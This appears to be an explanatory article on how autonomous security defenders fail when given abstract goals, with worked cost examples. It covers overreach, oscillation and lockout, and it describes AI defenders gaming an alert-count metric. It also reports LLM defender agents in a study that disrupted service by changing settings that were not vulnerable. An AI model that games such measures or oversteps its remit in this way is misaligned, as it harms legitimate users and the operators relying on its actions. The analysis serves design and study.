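# How self-protecting computer systems fail when given abstract security goals

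## What is a self-protecting system, and what is an abstract security goal?

A self-protecting system is a computer that detects threats to itself as it runs and acts against them without waiting for a person. The action can be slight, such as asking a user for a second proof of identity, or drastic, such as cutting a server off from the network. The part of the system that chooses and takes these actions is called the defender. It may be a set of fixed rules, a controller like the one in a thermostat, a policy that a program has learned by trial and error, or a language model. An abstract security goal is an instruction people give the defender that describes a desired condition, such as "keep the system secure", but doesn't specify which actions or side effects are acceptable.

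The idea of a self-protecting system grew out of autonomic computing, a research programme that IBM began in 2001 on systems that manage themselves from high-level objectives. Self-protecting systems are a kind of self-adaptive system, meaning software that adjusts its own behaviour. *Defining Self-adaptive Systems* (Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele, 2025) reviewed 314 papers on self-adaptive systems and found only nine that set out to define them formally. None of the nine definitions is broadly accepted. *A Systematic Survey of Self-Protecting Software Systems* (Yuan, Esfahani and Malek, 2014) gives a workable definition of self-protecting systems as autonomic systems that can detect and mitigate security threats at run time with little human intervention.

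### An online bank

An imaginary online bank handles one million login sessions a day, about twelve a second, on 40 servers. Its defender has four responses. It can demand extra authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. It can block an internet address, which stops everyone who shares that address, possibly a whole office. It can lock an account, which shuts out the customer as well as whoever has stolen the password. And it can isolate a server, which removes a fortieth of the bank's capacity and cuts off every session running there.

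Security specialists usually divide security into three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information, so a stranger cannot see a customer's bank balance. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or systems without authority, so the balance changes only when a real payment goes through. Availability means that legitimate users can reach the service when they need it. A thief with a stolen password threatens confidentiality and integrity, while a flood of junk traffic or a defender that isolates too many servers threatens availability. Because availability is part of security, a defender that makes the bank unreachable has damaged the bank's security, even if it kept attackers out.

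### One suspicious login

The standard model of how such a system runs comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003). In it, an "autonomic manager" is attached to a "managed element", which could be anything from a printer to an entire business. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans an action and executes it, and all four steps share a store of knowledge. The model is usually called the MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four steps and "knowledge". Petrovska and colleagues still treat it as the field's reference model, though they complain that it fits any self-managing system and that its two parts are too loosely defined.

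Suppose someone enters four wrong passwords and then logs in to a customer's bank account at 3:10 a.m., from an unfamiliar phone in a country where the customer has never used the bank.

In the first step, monitoring, the login servers send the defender a record of the attempt, with the time, address, device type and four failures. Records from twelve sessions a second arrive mixed together, so this step also has to pick out those that belong to one account or address and discard most of the others.

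In the analysis step, the defender compares the record with the customer's history, which shows only two devices in three years, both used in the same city. It also finds failed logins to 30 other accounts from the same address within the hour. This doesn't prove theft, because the customer may be on holiday with a new phone, using a mobile network that puts thousands of subscribers behind one address. The analysis therefore produces an estimate, such as a 60 per cent chance that the session is hostile.

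During planning, the defender uses the estimate to choose a response. Asking for a code takes an honest customer a minute and stops a thief who has only the password. Locking the account would also stop a thief who has taken the customer's old phone, but it would leave an honest traveller without access to money. The defender chooses the code. It then executes the plan by having the login service hold the session and send the message.

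The shared knowledge includes the customer's known devices, a map of which services depend on which servers, the history of attacks, and the goal. The goal matters most at the planning step, because a figure of 60 per cent is not enough to choose between a code and a lock. The goal also has to define how much inconvenience to honest customers a given reduction in theft is worth.

The loop then repeats, with the results of the defender's own action added to the evidence. The estimate falls if the right code comes back. If no code arrives within five minutes, the estimate rises and the defender may lock the account. The same thing can happen to a customer who is abroad and can't reply because their phone has no signal.

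The analysis can make two kinds of error. A false positive is legitimate activity that the detector flags as hostile, like the traveller's login. A false negative is hostile activity that the detector misses. Chess, Palmer and White argued in *Security in an autonomic computing environment* that intrusion detection will always be approximate and that even the best methods make one or both kinds of error. The designer can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other. If the bank's defender acts at a threshold of 40 per cent instead of 60, it catches more thieves but also stops more travellers.

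With so many sessions, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags one legitimate session in a thousand, the bank has about 1,000 false positives a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 83 hours, which is a full day's work for about ten analysts. That workload is a good practical reason to let the defender act alone. When it does, nobody looks at most of its mistakes unless a customer complains.

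### The protecting part and the protected part

Yuan and colleagues divide a self-protecting system into a protected part and a protecting part. The protected part does the ordinary work. At the bank, it consists of the accounts database, the payment service and the login pages. The protecting part observes that work and changes it. The two parts differ in function and may well run on the same machines.

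In the design by Chess and colleagues, the protecting part is a management unit that controls access to every channel through which its element receives resources or delivers services. The unit can block an attacker on any of these channels, but it can also block legitimate users. This control also makes it a valuable target. If an intruder plants a back door in an ordinary program, blocking a network route may be enough to stop the leak. But Chess and colleagues pointed out that if an intruder rewrites the management unit's policy, the system will use every resource it has to keep the leak going.

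Yuan and colleagues sort protecting parts into three levels by how much they can do. At the lowest level, "monitor and detect", the system only recognises a threat; the bank's defender would flag the night-time login but take no action. At "respond and protect", the system also acts, as when it demands the code. At "plan and prevent", it uses past events to strengthen itself against later ones. For example, after a week of password guessing, the bank's defender might require a code for every login from a new device, before any session looks suspicious. A mistake at this level can affect every customer who buys a new phone.

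*The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, by Ganek and Corbi of IBM, describes five stages of automation, ordered by how much work is left to people. In the first two, staff analyse the data and take the actions. In the third, the software recommends actions and staff approve them. In the fourth, the software acts by itself. In the fifth, business policy governs the whole operation, and people adjust the objectives. An abstract goal becomes the main means of control only in this last stage, when people have mostly stopped choosing individual actions.

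### From the manifesto to language models

Automated defence is older than the term "self-protecting system". In the 1990s IBM built an "immune system" against computer viruses. Antivirus software on a customer's machine sent a suspect file to an analysis centre, which let the file spread in a sealed environment, extracted a pattern for recognising it, tested the cure and distributed it. Chess and colleagues recalled that experts, including some on the project, doubted that a machine could match a skilled analyst. By their account, it did as well or better on typical viruses, and its patterns raised fewer false alarms. IBM was reporting on its own product, though, and the task suited automation unusually well. The centre could test each cure before release, and a good cure did nothing to a healthy machine. Locking a bank account cannot be tested in advance in this way, and it harms a legitimate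 customer if the suspicion is wrong.

The research programme took its name and its ambition from IBM's *Autonomic Computing*, an October 2001 manifesto by Paul Horn, the company's head of research. Software environments had grown to tens of millions of lines of code, and Horn warned that there would soon be too few skilled people to run systems this complex. He proposed modelling them on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. Self-protection was one of eight characteristics he listed for such a system, and he argued that it was needed because there would not be enough experts to handle each incident. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how often such a system should act, how much delay it could accept between an action and its effect, or how either would affect stability.

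Two years later, Kephart and Chess turned the manifesto into a research agenda. They reduced self-management to four aspects (configuration, optimisation, healing and protection). They expected people to hand over control gradually, with software first collecting information, then advising, and then taking over lower-level decisions as trust in it grew.

Security researchers were reaching a similar position. They had focused mostly on detecting intrusions, and an administrator usually triggered the response by hand. Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) argued in *A taxonomy of intrusion response systems* that attacks had become too complex and spread too fast for manual response. Administrators in a hurry also disconnected machines that no attacker had touched, so disproportionate responses existed well before autonomous defenders.

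By 2014 there was enough work on self-protecting systems for Yuan and colleagues to survey it systematically. The broader field of self-adaptive systems had by then moved a long way towards systems that run without people. The review *Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) covered 293 papers from three decades, 105 of which mainly contributed technology. Of those 105, 81 per cent used a closed loop and 18 per cent included a human in the loop. These figures describe research designs, and companies may well be more cautious with live systems.

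The newest defenders put a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, in charge of some or all of the loop. The model reads alerts and logs and proposes or carries out responses. With earlier defenders, an engineer had to translate "keep the system secure" into rules, thresholds or a numerical score before the software could use it, and doing so could reveal gaps in the goal. A language model can take the sentence as written. Horn hoped for this in 2001, when he proposed in the manifesto that companies give their computers instructions in "plainspeak".

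### A concrete rule and an abstract goal

The alternative to an abstract goal is a rule that names the trigger and the action. A well-known example is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards. The rule, as reproduced in WithPCI's *8.3.4 Invalid authentication attempts are limited by*, is to lock the user ID after no more than ten invalid attempts and keep it locked for at least 30 minutes or until the user has confirmed their identity. Suppose the imaginary bank applies the same rule to its customers.

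A programmer can put such a rule directly into code. OpenStack's *PCI-DSS requirement* (2025), a design record from an open-source cloud project, describes a login service that checks at each attempt whether a lockout is still in force. An auditor can verify compliance by reading the configuration, and a customer can learn in advance what happens after ten wrong passwords. The number is a matter of judgement, and the limit was six when the council explained the purpose of lockout in *What is the purpose of requiring account lockout* (2014).

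The standard prints the objective behind the current rule beside it: "An authentication factor cannot be guessed in a brute force, online attack." An organisation may meet the objective by other means if it can show that they work. This objective concerns one kind of attack on one part of the system, so it is narrower than "Keep the system secure", which covers every attack on every part.

Designers wanted the broader kind partly because a rule covers only the case its author foresaw. An attacker who tries one common password on each of 100,000 accounts makes a single failed attempt per account, so the ten-attempt limit is never reached. A defender with a goal could notice the pattern across accounts and respond to it. Kephart and Chess expected the problem to grow, because designers of interconnected systems can anticipate fewer and fewer of the interactions among components. Rules are also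 hard to manage in large numbers. Chess and colleagues observed that even the best-run systems conform only approximately to their owners' security policies, because experts also struggle to turn a policy into thousands of settings. They wanted owners to deal only with overall business objectives and standards, and the system to derive the rest. The customers in Horn's manifesto likewise asked to set the security policy and then "have the system figure out the implementation details".

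Kephart and Chess describe high-level policies as specifying "what is desired, not how it is to be accomplished". A system that works out the "how" for itself will pursue a badly stated goal just as it would a good one. They expected autonomic systems to make human error rarer but to "greatly magnify the consequences" of any error in the goals. They added that such an error would be hard to trace, because a policy affects behaviour only indirectly. Designers would therefore have to get the goals right and also build systems that behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

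A defender with an abstract security goal can fail in three main ways. It overreaches when its response is expected to do more harm to legitimate activity than it prevents. For example, the bank's defender might isolate ten servers to stop the use of one stolen password. It oscillates when late evidence or the effects of its own actions make it switch repeatedly between states. The bank's defender might block a busy address, unblock it when it detects less traffic, and then block it again. It causes a lockout when its response cuts off legitimate users or operators, sometimes including the engineers needed to reverse the response.

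## Why does "keep the system secure" not tell a defender what to do?

An engineer who tells the bank's defender to "keep the system secure" hasn't decided which of confidentiality, integrity and availability should give way when they conflict, whose losses count, or how much disruption the bank will accept. The defender can't choose a response without some answer to these questions, so if no person provides one, it will act on the software's defaults.

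### When the properties conflict

People often use "secure" to mean that nobody gets in, forgetting that legitimate users need access. By that definition, a bank's computer system is secure when it is switched off. Nobody can read a balance or alter a payment, so confidentiality and integrity are preserved, but customers can't use the system either, so availability is lost. *Musings* (Farrow, 2014) quotes a 1989 joke by Gene Spafford, a professor at Purdue University, that "The only truly secure system is one that is powered off". Spafford added that he would still have doubts even if someone also encased the machine in concrete and kept it under armed guard behind lead-lined walls. A defender built to keep everyone out has no reason not to shut the system down.

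Ordinary attacks produce milder versions of the same conflict. Suppose an intruder is copying customer records from one of the bank's 40 servers at noon on payday. Isolating the server stops the copying but also cuts off every customer whose session runs there. If the defender instead finds signs that someone has altered balances in the accounts database, halting all payments protects integrity but keeps people's wages from arriving. Confidentiality and integrity can also conflict. The bank may keep detailed copies of its transactions to prove that nobody has tampered with a payment, but each copy gives an intruder more data to steal.

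In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial from the 1970s, Saltzer and Schroeder described a file owner who suddenly realises that the file contains sensitive data and withdraws a user's access while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but withdrawing access immediately "may severely disrupt the user". Which is worse depends on the data and the work, and the goal "keep the system secure" doesn't describe either.

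They also called preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, one would have to show that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. A system with a positive goal, such as loading each page within two seconds, can stop once it meets that goal, but a defender with a negative goal never reaches that point because there is always another address it could block.

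*Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) distinguishes goal policies, which sort a system's possible states into desirable and undesirable ones, from utility functions, which give each state a number. "Keep the system secure" is a goal policy. It works while the defender can reach a desirable state. During an attack, however, the only states within reach may be ones where either records are leaking or customers are cut off. The policy marks both as undesirable and gives the defender no way to rank them.

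### Whose losses count

Saltzer and Schroeder defined "unauthorized" as contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information, which in this case is arguably the bank. If the bank's own defender locks out an honest traveller, the traveller can't pay for a hotel. But under a literal reading of the definition, this isn't an unauthorized denial of use, because the bank's software did it on the bank's behalf.

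A wrong response can also hurt people who have no dealings with the bank's security staff. If the defender blocks a network address shared by an office, everyone there loses access. If it locks a tenant's account, the landlord may not receive the rent. Whoever sets the defender's goal has to decide whether to include these losses in it.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a session is hostile. Let L be the loss that a response averts if the session is hostile, and C the harm the response does if the session is legitimate. Acting then has an expected benefit of p × L and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The defender should act when the benefit is larger:

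p × L > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a thief would steal $5,000 from a bank account unless the defender locks it. If the bank counts only its own costs, the cost of a wrongful lock (C) might be $50 for a phone call and some staff time. The defender should then lock the account if the chance that the session is hostile is above 50/5,050, or about 1 per cent. If the bank also counts the customer's missed flight and lost day, C might be $1,000, and the threshold rises to 1,000/6,000, or about 17 per cent. Given the same evidence of a 5 per cent chance that the session is hostile, the defender would lock the account in the first case but not in the second.

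If the goal leaves out C, the threshold is zero, and any suspicion justifies action. The defender can never be certain that a login is innocent, so the goal would justify acting against every customer of the bank.

The formula is a version of an old rule of thumb from Robert Courtney, one of the first computer security professionals, that nobody should spend more on reducing a risk than it would cost to tolerate it. Another of his laws was that nothing useful can be said about a mechanism's security outside a specific application and environment. *Answering the Wrong Questions Is No Answer*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, cites both laws and says that how to secure a system against all threats is "a nonsensical question".

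The threshold depends on several assumptions, any of which might not hold at the bank. The formula assumes that the response averts the whole loss. If the lock comes after the thief has taken half the money, it averts only $2,500, and with C at $1,000 the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. The formula also assumes that the response does no harm when the session is hostile, but a lock shuts out the account's owner too. If the owner suffers the full $1,000 in either case, the defender should act only when p × L exceeds C, which puts the threshold at 20 per cent.

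The probability also has to be right. About six in ten of the sessions that the defender scores at 60 per cent should turn out to be hostile, which is hard to achieve when nearly all sessions are honest. The formula also evaluates each response separately. Isolating one server on a quiet night disrupts almost nothing, but isolating the tenth may overload the other thirty.

The formula also compares only one response with doing nothing, whereas the bank's defender has several. It judged the 3:10 a.m. login 60 per cent likely to be hostile, so locking the account beats doing nothing whether C is $50 or $1,000. But suppose the defender could also ask for a code, which would stop nine thieves in ten and cost an honest customer a dollar's worth of time. The expected net benefit of asking for the code is 0.6 × 4,500 − 0.4 × 1, or about $2,700. The expected net benefit of locking the account is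 0.6 × 5,000 − 0.4 × C, which is $2,980 if C is $50 and $2,600 if C is $1,000. The defender will therefore lock the account if it counts only the bank's own costs, but ask for the code if it also counts the traveller's.

### The habit of refusing when in doubt

The fail-safe default, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, can lead a designer to ignore C, the harm done by a wrongful response. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. This works well for deciding who may open a file, because a wrongly refused user will complain and the owner can fix the mistake, while a wrongly admitted intruder will keep quiet. But if a designer applies the same principle to a session that merely looks odd, the defender locks the account whenever it is in doubt, and a traveller without a phone signal may have no way to complain.

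### When a number replaces the aim

Nothing measures security directly, so the designer has to pick something a program can count. Alerts are an obvious choice because their number rises when attackers are active and falls when they give up. A falling count therefore looks like success.

The number of alerts stops being a good measure of security once the defender's job is to reduce it. About 1,000 honest customers a day set off an alert at the bank, many of them presumably travellers or people with new phones. Blocking all foreign logins would remove many of those alerts. Isolating a server would stop all alerts from its sensors. The defender could also make the detector less sensitive, and then the same thieves would get in without setting off an alert. Each of these actions lowers the count without making the bank safer in the sense its owners meant. Designers face the same problem when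 they train a defender by rewarding it for a score.

Kephart gave the example, from outside security, of a self-optimising database that may maximise the number of queries it answers per minute, whatever their type, although the business cares much more about some queries than others. At the bank, such a database might delay one slow payroll run to answer thousands of quick balance checks.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how much the choice of metric can matter for a defender. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had two agents running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, one attacking and one defending, for a total of 46 defences.

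| What counts as a successful defence | Successes out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| In addition, no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

In one match, both defenders patched a flaw, but one team scored 50 of the 200 points available for keeping services running and the other scored none. Balassone and colleagues found that defenders often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login, and lost availability as a result. The experiment was small, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and much stronger models now exist, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current defender could do. But the table counts the same 46 defences each time. An owner who looked only at patches would have thought more than half had gone well, although most of the defenders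 that patched something also disrupted the service.

### Errors in the goal

Kephart and Chess warn that self-management magnifies errors in goals. Suppose a wrongful lock costs $1,000, but someone at the bank enters $50. The defender then locks accounts whose sessions score between 1 and 17 per cent, although it should leave them alone at the true cost. At a score of 5 per cent, the expected benefit of a lock is $250 and the expected cost is $950, so each lock loses $700 on average. An analyst working from the wrong figure might lock 50 accounts in a shift and lose $35,000 before a colleague objected. If 2,000 sessions a day score around 5 per cent, the defender loses $1.4 million a day.

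Experience may not correct the mistake. Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes an argument that a new attack can show that a system needs another countermeasure, but no observation can show that it doesn't need one it already has. Schneier calls this "both true and not true", but mostly true. If a bank starts asking every customer for a code and a month passes without a theft, either the codes worked or no thief tried, and the defender can't tell which. So it keeps the codes, and adds something else after the next theft. Evidence about cost is easier to get, because the bank can count complaints and abandoned payments. Only a goal that includes cost can therefore give the defender a reason to relax its security.

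In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess expected people to find it hard to state goals correctly, because the goals would often be "complex, multidimensional, and conflicting". Even "maximize utility" requires someone to write a complicated function that weighs many attributes against each other. Kephart and Chess wanted psychologists to help design how a system asks people for their goals, since too many questions would overwhelm people and too few would leave them without the options they need. Two years later, Kephart still reported that people find utility functions "difficult and awkward to specify". For example, a bank manager knows that stranding a traveller is bad, but would struggle to say whether to count the harm as $400 or $4,000.

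Because people can get the goal wrong, Kephart and Chess proposed that the system should check its goals before accepting them, and guard against any that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the resources available. A goal that assigns no penalty to locking out a customer would be a good candidate for rejection. If such checks failed, the system would fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". This is sensible, but somebody still has to put those notions into the system, and stating what is acceptable is not much easier than stating the goal.

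An intruder could also introduce such an error deliberately. Without accessing any accounts, the intruder could change C from $1,000 to zero and make the bank's defender act against customers.

### The case for abstract goals

Fixed rules still involve a trade-off between theft and disruption. Someone who decides to lock an account after ten wrong passwords has chosen one balance between the two for every customer and every situation. The rule also misses attacks its author didn't foresee, such as trying only one password on each account.

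Writing more rules helps only up to a point. Kephart noted that the condition for acting may depend on data from several components at once, and even a simple rule has exceptions. For the rule "Update the operating system every four months", Kephart described good reasons to postpone an update, such as doubts about whether other software will still work or the system being too busy to shut down. An administrator who knows what the updates are for can handle such cases, and the hope is that a defender with a goal could do the same.

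*Adaptive Security and Trust Management for Autonomous Messaging Systems* (2022) makes a similar case for systems that adapt their own security. Such systems can cope with fuzzy definitions and uncertain conditions. They can also run in a faster, less secure state until an attack begins, then switch to a slower, safer one. But the work notes that adaptation is only as effective as the definition of the security goals. Someone still has to decide how strong the signs of an attack must be before the system slows down for everyone.

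The best recent evidence that abstract goals can work comes from repairing software, where a defender has more time than during an attack. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 250 tasks. For each task, the researchers inserted security flaws into a real open-source program. They gave the agent the program and a description of the threats it faced, but didn't reveal the type of flaw, its location or how many places were vulnerable. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67 per cent of its attempts and solved 79 per cent of the tasks within four attempts. The flaws covered 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages, probably too many for anyone to write a fixed rule for each.

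The scoring counted a repair only if it blocked the researchers' attacks and the program still passed tests of its normal functions. In the researchers' example, a file server has a flaw that lets outsiders read private files. An agent could stop the leak by disabling downloads, but that repair would fail because people use the server to download files. The tests were imperfect, and the researchers had to revise some that accepted incomplete repairs and others that rejected correct ones.

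For every task in this experiment, the researchers had written a repair that blocked the attacks and kept the program working, so an agent never had to give up one property for another. The bank's defender does face a trade-off at 3:10 a.m., because anything that stops a possible thief also inconveniences a possible traveller. To choose between asking for a code and locking the account, it needs to know how much that inconvenience matters.

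## When does a defender do more harm than the attack would?

A defender overreaches when it does more harm than it prevents. It commonly does so by ignoring what depends on the machine it acts on, acting against too many people or machines at once, choosing a response that nobody can undo, or taking many small steps whose harm adds up. All four can happen even when the defender is right that an attack is under way.

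### What depends on the server

Suppose the bank's defender estimates a 0.6 probability that an intruder controls one of the 40 servers. If the intruder is there, the bank will lose 20 server-hours by leaving the server connected, where a server-hour is the work one server does in an hour. Isolating the server therefore prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 20 = 12 server-hours. Isolating it for an hour while an analyst investigates seems to lose 1 server-hour. On these figures, the defender should isolate the server, for a net gain of 11 server-hours.

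But this server checks passwords for 30 others, which can't admit anyone without it. Isolating it takes away 31 server-hours of service, which turns the gain of 11 into a loss of 19. Even if the defender were certain of the intruder, isolation would do more harm than good, because it would prevent the loss of 20 server-hours but cause the loss of 31.

Customers who have already logged in may be able to carry on. If that halves the loss on the 30 servers, the total loss from isolation is 16 server-hours, which is still more than 12. If the bank has a standby password server, the loss falls back to about 1 server-hour. The defender can calculate these losses only if somebody has given it an accurate map of which servers depend on which.

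Dependencies can also make the attack worse. An intruder who controls the password server may be able to get into the 30 servers that trust it. If each of them would lose 2 server-hours as a result, the total damage rises from 20 server-hours to 80, isolation averts 48 on average, and the defender should isolate the password server after all. So a defender that uses the map to trace the effects of its own actions, but not those of the attack, will act too rarely.

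Kheir, Debar and colleagues (2009), in *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs*, used one graph to assess both attacks and responses, treating each as an incident whose impact spreads from a service to the services that depend on it. *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response* criticises earlier cost estimates for favouring availability over confidentiality and integrity. My server-hours have the same fault, since they measure lost service well but barely account for stolen customer records.

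A response can also work perfectly and still hurt the organisation. Motzek and colleagues (2017) distinguished the direct cost of deploying and maintaining a response from its side effects on the organisation's goals. A purely financial assessment ranks responses by direct cost. Disconnecting the bank's password server would rank near the top because it costs almost nothing to deploy.

### How researchers priced a response

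*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a defender compare an attack's damage cost with its response cost before acting. The damage cost is the most harm the attack could do if nobody stopped it. The response cost includes staff time and any downtime. If the response cost is higher, the defender should only log the attack. Lee and colleagues scored each type of attack on a relative scale, with a higher response cost for attacks that use more complex techniques.

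| Type of attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a machine | 100 | 40 or 60 |
| Gaining a user's access from outside | 50 | 20 or 40 |
| Making a service unavailable | 30 | 10 or 15 |
| Probing for information | 2 | 5 or 7 |

They then multiplied the damage by the target's importance, scored from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. But they proposed multiplying the response cost by the same number, so the target's importance cancels out when the two are compared. A defender using these scores would treat every machine alike, responding to a break-in and ignoring a probe whether the target was the bank's password server or a receptionist's computer.

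Lee and colleagues ran a test with data from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The data covered seven weeks of traffic from a simulated military network, with attacks inserted. They trained six versions of their detector on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. Ignoring every attack would have lost 38,256 points, while a perfect detector that followed the rule would have lost 24,046. When the defender responded to every attack it detected, the total loss was between 27,105 and 28,255, depending on the detector. When it followed the rule, the loss was about 9 per cent lower, between 24,646 and 25,776.

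The detectors were wrong about fewer than one connection in 500 and were equally accurate with and without the rule, so the saving came from not responding to some attacks. Those attacks must have been probes, the only ones in the table that do less harm than responding to them would.

The strength of this evidence depends on the scores. Lee and colleagues suggested first deciding which attacks deserve no response, then setting the response cost of those attacks above their damage cost, which comes close to assuming the result. They also scored each attack separately. An intruder who scans the network, gains a user's access and then takes full control would count as three attacks, so the 2 points for a probe don't include the break-in it prepares for.

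When a defender wrongly cuts off a legitimate connection, the penalty can be set equal to the damage of a denial-of-service attack on the same machine. This idea deserves wider use, because the two are the same to a customer who can't reach the bank.

*Evaluating the impact of automated intrusion response mechanisms* (Toth and Kruegel, 2002) came closer to the problem of the password server. It modelled a network and calculated how each possible response would affect its users and services, so that a defender could pick the one that did legitimate users the least harm. *Using Specification-Based Intrusion Detection for Automated Response* (Balepin, Maltsev and colleagues, 2003) described a defender for a single computer. This defender uses a map of the system to estimate how much harm each action would do. It can suspend an attack and then plan the rest of the response, even when it is unclear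 what is happening. The paper's early prototype was called the Automated Response Broker.

In *A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems*, Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) also compared the harm a response would do with the damage from an intrusion left alone, but they let the defender act before the intrusion was complete. Their defender adapts by recording which earlier responses succeeded, and they evaluated it by how much damage it prevented. Acting early leaves less time for damage, but the defender has less evidence, so more of the people it affects will be innocent.

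Many administrators and researchers distrusted the whole approach. UC Davis' *A Semantic-Based Approach for Automated Response to Attacks* (2004), a summary of a research project, sets out their main objection, which is that an attacker could launch a harmless attack that the defender mistakes for a serious one, and the response would cause far more loss of service than the attack. The project's answer was that an informed system would avoid this by weighing the benefit of stopping the attack against the effect on essential services. This is correct for the password server if the defender knows about the 30 other servers. It then won't isolate the password server to save 20 server-hours, however convincing the fake evidence is, though it will if its map is incomplete.

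### Acting on too wide a scope

A defender that blocks an address because of one session can easily shut out hundreds of other users. The suspicious login at 3:10 a.m. may have come from a mobile network that puts thousands of subscribers behind one address. Suppose 200 of the bank's customers will try to log in from that address during a block, and each refusal costs an honest customer $20 in time and trouble. If the defender is 60 per cent sure that one of the 200 is a thief who would steal $5,000, a block prevents an average loss of $3,000 but costs honest customers about $4,000.

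The 60 per cent suspicion averages only 0.3 per cent per customer at the address. Asking for a code only in the suspicious session avoids blocking the other customers and, unlike blocking the address, still works if the thief switches to another one.

The Welchia worm of August 2003 is an extreme example of a defender acting too widely. Another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had already published a patch. Somebody released Welchia to enter computers through the same flaw, delete Blaster, download the patch from Microsoft and restart the machine. This often repaired the individual computer, although its owner hadn't agreed to it. But Welchia then searched for more computers by sending large numbers of pings, short messages used to check whether a machine is there. The traffic clogged networks, including those of organisations whose machines were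 already safe. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Welchia protected other people's computers, so it wasn't a self-protecting system. But like the goal "keep the system secure", its instructions to remove an infection and close a security hole set no limit on how many machines it could act on or how much traffic it could generate.

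### Responses that nobody can undo

An analyst can reconnect a server that the defender disconnected by mistake, but if the defender wipes the server, the bank has to rebuild it and may lose any record of what the intruder did there.

Suppose a server that nothing else depends on takes 8 server-hours to wipe and rebuild. The defender again estimates a 0.6 chance of an intruder, and an analyst can find out for certain in an hour. Wiping the server immediately loses 8 server-hours. Disconnecting it for the hour, and wiping it only if the analyst finds an intruder, loses an average of 1 + 0.6 × 8, or 5.8. Both options cut off any intruder. Disconnecting first is better as long as the chance of an intruder is below seven in eight, and its advantage grows if the server's records are worth keeping. Balepin and colleagues' idea of suspending an attack before deciding what else to do has the same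 advantage.

Some responses are harder to reverse than they appear. On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released an update that made its antivirus software mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, for a virus. On affected Windows XP computers, the software quarantined the file. Quarantine is meant to be a cautious response, because it keeps the file so that it can be restored. But without svchost.exe, many computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so they couldn't receive the corrected update McAfee issued the same day, and technicians had to go from machine to machine to fix them.

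After misidentifying the file, the software did what its designers intended, and no person had to approve the quarantine. It made the same mistake on every computer with that version of the file. If a single analyst had made this mistake on one computer, it would have been a nuisance, probably limited to that computer.

### Small responses that add up

A hundred responses that would each do more good than harm on their own can do more harm than good together, because in computer defence their costs and benefits often aren't independent.

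Several responses that are each worth their cost can together cost more than the attack if they prevent the same loss. In the case of the stolen password, the expected theft is 0.6 × $5,000, or $3,000. Suppose three parts of the defender assess the threat separately. One would lock the account at an expected cost of $400, another would block the address for $1,500, and a third would isolate the server handling the session for $2,000. Each response costs less than $3,000, so all three go ahead, for a total of $3,900. The lock alone would have been enough, so the $3,500 spent on the other two prevented no further loss.

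Isolating a server can also do more harm when others are already isolated. If the bank needs 31 of its 40 servers to carry its payday load, the defender can isolate nine and still serve everyone except customers whose sessions it interrupts. If it isolates a tenth, the bank has to turn customers away. A defender that counts every isolation as the loss of one fortieth of the bank's capacity will miss this extra harm.

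A third problem is that the attacker can move again after the defender responds. Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues (2026), in *From attack trees to timed stochastic games*, give an example in which an attacker can approach a target by three paths. Blocking one path costs 1 unit, and blocking the point where they meet costs 2. A defender that always picks the response with the lowest immediate cost will block only the first path. If the attacker then tries the other two, the defender will block those as well, for a total of 3. If the attacker tries each remaining path with probability q, blocking paths one at a time costs 1 + 2q on average, so blocking the meeting point costs less whenever q is above one half. Caiazzi and colleagues prove that, for a general class of such models, choosing the lowest-cost response each time underestimates the total cost of the defence.

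In their example, the bigger response is better. A designer who tries to prevent overreach by making the defender always take the mildest available step may therefore cause more disruption overall.

Even a defender that never makes a mistake about who is attacking can cost more over time than the attacks would. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) analyses an idealised system with perfect detectors and finds that the total overhead of responding during attacks can exceed the total risk from occasional security failures, depending on how attacks unfold and how well the responses work. Suppose a protective mode slows the bank's payments, at a cost of $100 an hour, and attacks keep it switched on for 200 hours a month. The total is $20,000 a month, although no single hour costs enough to make anyone at the bank question it. If the attacks would otherwise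 succeed once a month and cost $10,000, the bank would do better to accept the loss.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages hit American banks, airlines and workplaces. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had disruptions in the same week, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed too. Officials and at least one bank blamed defensive patches.

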